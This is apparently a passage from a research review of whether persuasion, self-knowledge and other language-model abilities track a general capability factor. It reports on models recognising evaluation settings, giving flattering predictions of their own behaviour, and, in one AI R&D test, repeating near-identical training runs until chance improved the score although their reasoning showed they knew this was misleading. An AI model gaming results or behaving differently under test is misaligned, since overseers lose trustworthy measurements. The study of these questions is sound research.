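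Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive, but their two experiments only weakly support a gain from one model generation to the next. Both experiments included Grok 4, so it can serve as a baseline. When the topic was the minimum wage, the newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models gained an average of about 3 points relative to Grok 4, which could easily be due to chance.

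They also found that conversations with more sources and numbers changed views no more than others, which conflicts with the British results. Calls to action, such as urging people to contact their representative, were most strongly linked to changed views. But models may make such suggestions mostly to people who already seem to agree, so the calls to action could be an effect of persuasion rather than a cause.

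AI companies test for a related ability, harmful manipulation. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. Its planning had improved much more clearly, judging by the puzzles that Corrêa and colleagues used. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that the next version reached no new alert thresholds in Google's safety tests, so it also stayed below the one for manipulation. These comparisons could miss a modest gain, but the results are what we would expect if planning can improve without persuasion.

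### Persuasion and general capability scores

A few studies directly compare persuasion with a general capability score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between the two in conversations on nine controversial topics. In the 2025 edition, Claude, Gemini and GPT models were more capable and more persuasive than some versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Models that differ this much would probably rank in a similar order on most tests.

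Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on fifteen models, from Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played the listener wherever a test needed one. They measured general capability by averaging each model's standardised scores on a knowledge test and a test of following instructions. Eight of the persuasion tests gave consistent results. The table shows how five of them correlate with general capability:

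| Test | What the model tries to do | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social issue | 0.90 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Trick the listener into donating money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the listener of a false fact | −0.57 |

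The negative figure for False Claim mostly reflects how willing models were to argue for the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. More capable models were also more persuasive when only paragraphs that argued for the claim were counted. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused every game, so its score doesn't measure its ability.

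The tests correlated only weakly with each other, at 0.25 on average. After Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the part that general capability predicts, the average fell to 0.15. For example, the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01. General capability therefore explains some of what the tests share, and there is little sign of a separate persuasive ability behind all of them.

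Among the five strongest models, the average agreement between tests was zero. Five models are too few to establish much, and GPT-4.1-mini may be so easy to persuade that its responses don't distinguish between strong persuaders.

### Whether people set a ceiling

Measuring persuasion on human listeners could also hide differences between strong models. If there is a limit to how much one conversation can change anyone's view, every sufficiently good model will reach it, and further gains in ability won't show. A low correlation between persuasion and general capability among the best models would then be a result of this limit in the measure.

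In 2024, Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that the persuasiveness of single messages would soon reach a ceiling, because the best models already scored perfectly on coherence. The limit seems to come partly from the single-message format. In the later British experiments, a message from GPT-4o moved views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more.

More recent models have persuaded people more effectively than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first two experiments, the models had an average effect of 13.9 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition averaged 8.3 points, even though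 they were paid to prepare and offered cash prizes. The highest estimate for any individual human persuader was 9.9 points.

The spread among leading models is also hard to explain with a fixed ceiling. If GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 had all reached it, their effects should have been about equal, but Claude's combined effect was 7 points larger than Grok's. If GPT-5 had reached the ceiling, changing its prompt would also have made little difference.

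A softer limit is more plausible. Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, at around 55 words per message instead of 294. The models' persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and they lost their advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. They also made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37.

Across the experiment's conditions, persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. If that relation continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims, which would fill nearly 6,000 words at the models' usual density. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so few people would read that much. A more capable model might choose better claims, but it couldn't keep becoming more persuasive by adding more of them.

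The rating scale also limits how much persuasion a study can measure, because people who already agree can't move far. In the 2025 experiments, the estimated 15.9-point maximum rose to 26.5 among participants who initially disagreed. Researchers could better distinguish between strong models by testing them only on people who disagree and by also measuring behaviour. In a donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 raised giving by 21.3 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6 pence for professional fundraisers.

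These effects may not last or carry over to ordinary life. When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found little effect even from repeated exposure. If all models have small effects outside paid surveys, differences in their ability will be even harder to detect there.

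### General capability or training for persuasion

The reward model is the clearest case of improving persuasion alone. It raised the Llama models' persuasiveness by 2.32 points, about what they would gain from 19 times the training computation. That much computation would also have improved their mathematics and coding, but the reward model only chose between replies in an argument, so the models got no better at mathematics. An improvement through the general factor would have raised each ability in proportion to its loading, so this one can't have come through that factor.

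Slowing the models down reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points, though their parameters and knowledge stayed the same. A persuasion score therefore depends heavily on how much a model says and how fast, which most benchmarks don't measure.

General post-training may still improve persuasion as a side effect. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o raised persuasion by 3.50 points, and outsiders don't know whether the company intended this. The update might have improved several abilities at once, or only made the model more likely to list facts. To find out, researchers would have to run the same persuasion experiment on one model before and after training it on mathematics or planning, keeping the prompt and message length the same. None of the experiments above did this.

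So far, persuasion seems to depend only partly on general capability. A model needs enough capability to write coherently and know relevant facts, so weak models persuade poorly. Beyond that point, prompts and training aimed at persuasion have produced larger gains than a tenfold increase in computation. A developer who improves a model's planning with a new scaffold therefore has little reason to expect a similar gain in persuasion, and a model could become much more persuasive without any change in its planning score.

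## What a model knows about itself

Before giving a model the two-day database job, a developer might ask it which tools it can run, whether it would skip the backup if a user told it to hurry, and how likely it is to finish. Once the work starts, the developer might also ask whether anything unusual is happening in its processing. Each answer draws on a different kind of self-knowledge, and researchers can check all four.

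| Part of self-modelling | Example question | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about oneself | Can you browse the internet? | Look at the set-up |
| Predicting one's own behaviour | How often would you drop a correct answer if a user objected? | Run the situation many times |
| Judging one's chance of success | How likely are you to solve this task? | Let the model try |
| Reporting internal states | Do you notice an unusual thought? | Change the state and see whether the report changes |

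A model can do well on one part of self-knowledge and badly on another because the information comes from different sources. It can call itself a language model just by repeating a sentence from its training, for example, but a habit such as giving in to pushy users shows up only across many conversations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests that nothing in the processing of a single prompt represents such a habit, so the model has no internal record of it to report. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also treats reporting learned habits and reporting current internal states as separate abilities.

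### The Situational Awareness Dataset

The first broad test was the Situational Awareness Dataset. Laine and colleagues gave its 13,000 questions to 16 models, and all of them did better than guessing. Claude 3 Opus did best but was still far below the human baseline on some tasks. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, only partly predicted the results.

Laine and colleagues also compared pretrained models with versions tuned to act as assistants. The tuned versions scored higher on situational awareness but no higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This is a counterexample to the idea that elicitation lifts all abilities together. If tuning had raised the general factor, general knowledge should have risen in proportion to its loading on that factor. Better handling of multiple-choice questions can't easily explain the difference either, since that would have raised MMLU scores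 too.

The advantage isn't uniform, though. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* lists scores on a shorter version of the dataset, which has five of the sixteen tasks according to UK Government BEIS's *SAD*. It includes three pairs of Llama 2 models:

| | Pretrained only | Tuned for chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 42% | 49% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 51% |

The average is 46% in both columns, so the advantage that Laine and colleagues found must come mostly from other tasks or other models. Even so, neither result is consistent with a tuning step that improves every ability.

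Scores have risen since 2024. The newest model on the list, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, scores 85%, compared with 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 67% for Claude 3 Opus. But the ranking doesn't closely follow general capability. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, scores 56%, below the 61% of a GPT-4 version from June 2023.

**Recognising a test.** Some of the questions show a model a piece of text and ask whether it comes from pretraining, fine-tuning, testing or real use. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) reused 1,200 of them in a larger benchmark, where guessing would get 28% right. They compared 18 models with 36 people on a sample of the benchmark, and identifying where a text came from was the only ability on which the median model beat the human average.

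That doesn't necessarily mean models know much about their own situation. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work by Needham and colleagues, in which models and people largely agreed on which scenarios looked authentic. The signs of a test included evaluation jargon, a tool for submitting answers and unusually formal wording. A model could notice all of these just by reading well.

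### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might predict its own behaviour correctly because it knows how AI assistants usually behave. Its predictions show that it knows something about itself in particular only if they are more accurate than those of an outsider with the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) makes this the test of introspection.

Blandfort and Pawar applied the test to twelve models on nine public evaluations. One evaluation measures, for each school or university subject, how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. They measured these rates, asked the models to predict them, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates. They also asked the models about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour.

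| What the models saw | Answers about itself | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself was no better than asking about AI agents in general. Averaging the other models' measured behaviour, without questioning any model, gave a correlation of 0.53.

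This would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, since no model would have distinctive behavior to predict. On some evaluations, models do behave nearly alike. For example, only about 4% of the reliable variation in which subjects are hard for a model is specific to that model. On tests of whether an agent breaks a company's policies, the figure is about 97%. The models' predictions there were still poor, but they were also harder to make because the models saw only the start of each long interaction.

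The one clear effect of asking about the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models estimated rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject.

Stronger models' self-reports weren't noticeably better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, direct self-reports from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had correlations only 0.02 higher than those from smaller models, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17. Turning on reasoning largely didn't change these self-reports. Reasoning did improve predictions from the exact questions for two of the three models, but answers about AI agents in general improved just as much, so the models had apparently become better at working out how an assistant would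 respond.

**Training for self-prediction.** *Looking Inward* (2024) found that most models not trained for self-prediction predicted their own answers less accurately than a rule that always names the most common answer. Only GPT-4o beat the rule, and only slightly. Training improved the predictions, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. This suggests the first model had some information about itself that the records didn't contain.

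Ordinary training may sometimes have this effect by accident. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to respond to 500 questions with randomly chosen words. The model could then answer "What will my first word likely be?", though its training had included no such questions.

These successes all involve single responses. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on the models' own measured rates. The models improved at the kind of prediction they were trained on, but did not improve broadly at other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described their earlier behaviour.

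### Judging the chance of success

A model can misjudge its chances of solving a task in two ways. If it gives itself a 90% chance on every task it will solve and 80% on every task it will fail, it distinguishes the tasks perfectly but is badly overconfident about the ones it fails. A model that gives every task a 50% chance and solves half of them isn't overconfident, but its estimates are useless for deciding which tasks to attempt.

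In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them try the tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at giving higher estimates to the tasks they solved than to the ones they failed.

Newer and larger models generally weren't better at telling the tasks they could solve from the ones they couldn't. Claude models were the exception, becoming less overconfident and better at this distinction as their general capability rose. But most Claude models were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers turned reasoning off for this experiment because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

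In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. A job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could solve about half the jobs. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to accept only about half of the offers, and its profits rose. It had become more cautious but no better at telling which jobs it could do. A small drop in its estimated chance of success made it turn down many more offers. GPT-4.1's estimates stayed high, and it made almost no profit.

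Barkan and colleagues tested longer work by giving ten models 499 real software problems and asking them to re-estimate their chance of success after every step. Here too, models trained to reason were no better than the others at predicting success, and in some cases worse. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found systematic overconfidence in agents.

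*Blind Spots* (2026), a more recent comparison, found less overconfidence in a stronger model, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model had more self-knowledge. Models estimated their chances of success on command-line tasks before attempting them. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its own by 38. Two models could show the same errors if both predicted an 80% success rate and one solved 67% of the tasks while the other solved 42%. The stronger model's prediction would be more accurate only because it solved more tasks.

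General capability could therefore improve one measure of self-knowledge automatically and leave the other unchanged. The second measure is more useful to a developer deciding which parts of the database job to hand over, because it's about distinguishing one task from another.

### Reports on internal states

When a model says that it is thinking about bread, nobody can tell from the conversation whether the statement reflects anything inside the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got round this by putting known states into Claude models. (Anthropic first published the study in 2025.)

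The method works on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Lindsey recorded the activations $a_w$ at one layer of the network, just before the model answered "Tell me about bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the activations $h$ at the same layer while the model answered a different question:

$$v_w = a_w - \overline{a_{w'}}, \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha\, v_w$$

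Here $v_w$ is a pattern that represents the concept of bread, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, researchers told the model that they might inject thoughts, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word. If it had already written the word, it could have noticed the concept by reading its own answer.

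Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injected concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best layer and strength. It often missed weaker injections, and stronger ones made it ramble about the concept. Without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything in 100 trials. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, did best, but among the others, success wasn't strongly related to capability.

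None of the pretrained models showed any net success. They often claimed to detect injected thoughts when there were none. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found the same in open models and then traced the effect of each training stage. The table gives its results for Gemma3-27B:

| Version | Claims a thought, with injection | Claims a thought, without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | about 40% | 42.3% |
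| Tuned assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Tuned assistant, refusals suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The pretrained model claims to detect an injected thought equally often whether or not there is one, so its reports carry no information. After tuning, its reports are informative but rare. The last row shows the results after removing the activation pattern that makes the model refuse requests. Training the model to refuse had apparently also taught it to deny having thoughts. Even with the pattern removed, the model both detected the injection and named the right concept only 24.1% of the time.

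In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability appeared after direct preference optimisation, which shows a model pairs of answers and trains it to prefer the better one in each pair. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers didn't produce it. Training on pairs from any one subject produced the ability to some degree, and leaving out any one subject didn't remove it.

A simpler explanation for detection is that an injection might just push a model towards saying yes. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this problem in small models, which an injection can also push towards yes on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. This push can't fully explain detection in Gemma. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, and injected the difference between the two concepts, then the exact opposite of that difference.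 If detection were only a push towards yes, the opposite injection should push towards no, but the model detected both injections in 23% of the pairs.

A more serious objection is that models notice only that something is odd. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Lindsey's own data partly fit this, since Opus 4.1 also reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with a strong random pattern that had no known meaning.

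The ability also doesn't extend to every state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), an injected pain state changed a model's behaviour, and the researchers could read the state from the activations where the answer formed. They could also train the model to name it without error. Without such training, the model almost never reported the state more often than in matched controls, and the largest excess was 2.2 percentage points.

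### What tuning adds

Tuning might improve self-modelling scores by teaching a model to play the part of an AI assistant. Most text that says "you" or "I" is about people, so a pretrained model asked whether it can eat may answer as a person would. After tuning, it answers as an assistant and gets the question right without having learned anything new about itself. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) stresses that nobody checks a model's internal states during this training, so nothing ensures that what it learns to say about itself matches them.

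Tuning changes how models talk. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the word "experience" appeared in 15% of a small pretrained model's answers to introspective questions and in 35% of its tuned version's. "Philosophy" rose from under 9% to 34%. The two versions received differently formatted prompts, which may explain part of the change.

Tuning may instead expose knowledge the model already has. The strongest evidence comes from changes made to Gemma after tuning. Suppressing refusals raised its detection rate by 53 percentage points without teaching it anything about itself. Training a single list of numbers to add to its activations raised detection by 75 points, including on concepts not used in the training. Such small changes could hardly have created a new ability.

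Preference training seems to have given models the ability to report on their activations as a by-product, and the habit of denial then hid most of that ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that pretrained models lack the circuit that tuned models use for detection, so training didn't simply expose an existing ability. Learning a role can't fully explain why the reports became accurate either, because preference training on unrelated subjects doesn't teach a model to describe its activations.

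Tuned models probably know more about themselves mainly because tuning gives them the role of an assistant. This could be tested by giving a pretrained model a short description of itself and a few example answers in that role, then asking about facts the description doesn't mention. If it did as well as the tuned version, tuning would have supplied little more than the role. Either way, the gain is specific to self-modelling, and developers shouldn't expect planning to improve too.

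### How loosely the parts go together

None of the factor studies had scores for self-modelling. *AwarenessBench*, by Li and colleagues, helps fill this gap by covering 15 abilities in four groups. Across the 18 models tested, correlations between individual abilities range from −0.70 to 0.91, so there is no positive manifold, the pattern in which all abilities correlate positively.

Some of the negative correlations may come from odd measures. One test scores a model on whether it names the same favourite ice cream flavour ten times, which has little to do with self-knowledge. But a table of group scores, limited to tests that people could also take, shows weak correlations too. Self-awareness in that table mainly means telling which questions one can answer. It correlates at only 0.15 with metacognition, which includes giving accurate confidence ratings, compared with 0.45 for a group that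 combines planning, causal reasoning and recognising tests, and 0.74 for understanding other people. With 18 models, the 95% interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.3 to 0.6.

The same table contains a small test of co-elicitation, because it lists Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned off and on:

| Group | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 41.1 | 47.1 |
| Self-awareness | 65.9 | 56.3 |
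| Understanding other people | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| Planning, causal reasoning and recognising tests | 44.1 | 40.5 |

Two groups rose and two fell. The results come from only one model, and the table has no margins of error, so the smaller changes may be noise. The largest change is a drop of almost ten points in the model's ability to tell which questions it can answer, which a rise in the general factor couldn't have caused.

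## Abilities the factor predicts poorly, and how far apart they can arrive

In most studies of language models, the general factor accounts for about three quarters of the variation in benchmark scores. Part of the rest is noise, and part comes from models being better or worse at particular abilities than their general scores predict. A company that tracked only general capability would misjudge those abilities and could be surprised by when models gain them.

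### A contrast between Claude and OpenAI models

In late 2025, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the benchmark scores behind its index. It included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve largest ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

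Half is well below the three quarters found in other studies. Leaving out models with few recent scores probably removed many weak ones, which lowers the correlations. The benchmarks were also more varied than usual, and some involved watching videos or operating a computer.

These benchmarks had the largest weights on the second component:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
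| The Agent Company | Does office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a computer through its screen | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a computer through its screen | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicts from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
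| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model high on this component is better at agentic tasks than its general capability would suggest, and worse at vision and hard mathematics. It must still have some ability in vision, since the agentic benchmarks OSWorld and OSUniverse require a model to read a screen.

Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness" because Anthropic made the five models that score highest on it: two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. OpenAI made the five that score lowest: GPT-5, o4-mini and three models from the GPT-4o family. The component could therefore just as well have been named after OpenAI. GPT-5 is far stronger than GPT-4o-mini, yet both are at the low end, so a model's score reflects what it is relatively good at and is a poor guide to how strong it is.

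Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics because the company concentrated on agentic coding and didn't invest separately in mathematics. If so, that would be evidence that training on one ability doesn't fully carry over to others. But a company's models may also resemble each other because each one reuses data and methods from the last, even if no one intended the result.

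The component is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and even this may overstate its significance. Estimating missing scores from similar models can make groups of models look more alike than they are, and the random tables used for comparison wouldn't reproduce that effect. However, the second factor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found also has Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet towards one end.

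Progress can still be broad even if developers have to work on each ability separately. Epoch AI points out that companies can keep raising every benchmark as long as they have suitable training data and enough computation, but they would have to pay for every improvement. The order in which abilities arrive would depend on which ones companies choose to fund.

### Four dimensions instead of one

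In September 2026, researchers published a version of Epoch AI's index with four dimensions to compare models with people, which a single dimension does poorly. Most people solve nearly all the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on GPQA's science questions, while many models do the opposite.

In their version, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ has the form

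$$\text{score}(m,b) = c_b + (1-c_b)\,\sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_{bk}\,\theta_{mk} - d_b\Big)$$

where $c_b$ is the score from guessing, $d_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\theta_{mk}$ is the model's level on ability $k$, and $a_{bk}$ is how much the benchmark draws on that ability. Because the abilities add up, a model with strong scientific knowledge can make up for being weak at puzzles. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation never settled on an answer.

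They named each dimension after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

| Dimension | Main benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, questions on hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human group |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro, GBAEval | About level with a skilled generalist |
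| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ, an older test called ARC | Unknown, because nobody has run the newest models on the main benchmarks |

The last dimension may reflect the age of the tests more than a separate ability. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly have no results for models released after mid-2024.

Four dimensions predicted left-out scores much better than one, by about 1,000 points, with a margin of 33, on a cross-validation measure that doesn't translate directly into percentage points of error. But the comparison included the human groups and the puzzles that people find easy, which a single dimension was bound to fit badly, so the advantage might be much smaller for language models alone.

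The data are also sparse, with scores in only 6% of the table and about six scores for the average model or human group. Repeated runs of the calculation on so little data produced two different sets of dimensions, and the runs all agreed only after the researchers added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and they favored solutions in which each new model in a series, such as Claude Opus, was better than the one before. The second assumption seems to push up the estimates of all four abilities with each release, so the results can't be independent evidence that the abilities rise together.

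Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mostly on agentic capabilities, while fitting the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models are still below the average person in fluid intelligence but will soon pass every human group in agentic work. The four dimensions are a reasonable way to organise the benchmarks, but the comparisons with people are much less certain.

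### Safety benchmarks and propensities

Some of the weakest correlations with general capability come from tests of how models tend to behave. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measured general capability. They computed a first principal component from twelve capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K. It explained 78.3% of the variance in scores among 27 base models and 70.8% among 26 chat models. They calculated the rank correlation between models' positions on this component and their scores on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer.

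Some of their results for chat models are:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attack prompts | −0.28 |
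| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures are mostly of historical interest. With only 26 models, correlations as weak as the one for GCG could easily arise by chance.

The factor can predict an ability well even when the reported correlation is negative. The figure for WMDP is negative only because Ren and colleagues counted hazardous knowledge as unsafe. The knowledge itself correlates with general capability at 0.88, more strongly than moral knowledge does, so a general score would have predicted hazardous knowledge well.

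Sycophancy differs because it is a propensity rather than an ability. A model that agrees with a user's wrong answer may be able to give the right one. We can often distinguish a propensity from a missing ability by changing the instructions. If a sycophantic model argues competently against the user when told to, it already had the ability. A model probably lacks the ability to solve a problem if it fails however we ask, even with extra tools and time.

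A model usually needs further training to gain an ability it lacks, but a new prompt can change its propensities in an afternoon. So if a model already has the skills to manipulate users, past rates of progress are little help in predicting when it will start.

Ren and colleagues found that scores on tests of moral knowledge correlated with general capability and scores on tests of moral behaviour did not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation. For example, scores on the two halves of BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlate with general capability in opposite directions. The correlation is −0.37 for questions that don't contain enough information, where a model should decline to guess, and 0.77 for questions that contain the answer.

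**Two measures of calibration.** Even the choice of formula can change the correlation. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is one of the parts of self-modelling. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of measuring it on MMLU. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be right, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 among chat models. A measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score combines two things:

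$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c - c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence and $p_c$ is the share of answers at that confidence that are right. The first term is the calibration error. The second term shrinks when the model gets nearly everything right.

Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. Another is 95% confident in every answer and gets 90% right. It is slightly overconfident, but its Brier score is much better at 0.09 (lower is better). A company using the Brier score would conclude that self-knowledge rises with general capability, when most of the improvement comes from knowing more answers.

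Chat models also had 11.5% more calibration error than base models on average. Assistant tuning may therefore have worsened calibration, though it improved other parts of self-knowledge in the experiments of Laine and colleagues.

### Abilities that every model lacks

Factor analysis works only on differences between models. If every model scores zero on a test because they all lack the ability, or if they all get full marks, the test can't correlate with anything. The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative way of evaluating AI, argues that this makes the method unreliable in a fast-moving field, because an ability can be missing from one generation of models and universal in the next. In 2023, planning was close to being an ability that every model lacked. GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning puzzles that Corrêa and colleagues later used.

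The team also finds it inconsistent to say that models have one to three underlying abilities and also that their performance is jagged, meaning strong on some tasks and surprisingly weak on others. This objection is less convincing because each benchmark has its own residual in the one-factor equation, so a model can be very uneven even if a single factor explains three quarters of the variance.

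Their alternative starts from the questions instead of the models. They define 18 abilities in advance, rate how much of each a question demands, and find the level at which each model begins to fail. An ability that no model has would then show up as a set of demanding questions that every model gets wrong. The ratings predict performance fairly well. Given two questions from unfamiliar kinds of task, one that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher probability of success to the one it got right 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The 15 models in that test are now old, and none was a modern agent.

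**Solving problems and inventing methods.** The most striking recent contrast is between mathematics and research. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

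In the same period, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, and no internet access, to develop a post-training technique that beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

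GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for how much the technique slowed training, or 35% on a more generous reading. The model seems to have arrived at the technique by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

These percentages aren't comparable with the 94% on FrontierMath, because that is a share of problems solved, while the 15% is measured against a successful human invention. Many human researchers given the same task would also fail to match a good published method. Still, other tests also suggest that models are weak at inventing methods. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other recent models a similar research task, and none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented methods either.

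It is less clear which ability is missing. Newer models that had apparently memorised the human method still didn't match its published results, so part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea. Propensities may have contributed too. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their reasoning shows they knew this would be misleading. Those repeats used computing time that could have gone to testing new ideas.

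The gap is smaller for ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored an average of 65% when graded by the standards Epoch AI applies to human work.

### From correlations to years

Even a correlation of 0.8 with the general factor leaves room for abilities to arrive well apart. The factor explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in an ability with that correlation, which leaves 36% for the residual. The residual's standard deviation is therefore √0.36, or 0.6, of the ability's own standard deviation.

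Now take two such abilities with independent residuals. The factor contributes equally to both, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The difference between them has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.36 + 0.36} \approx 0.85$$

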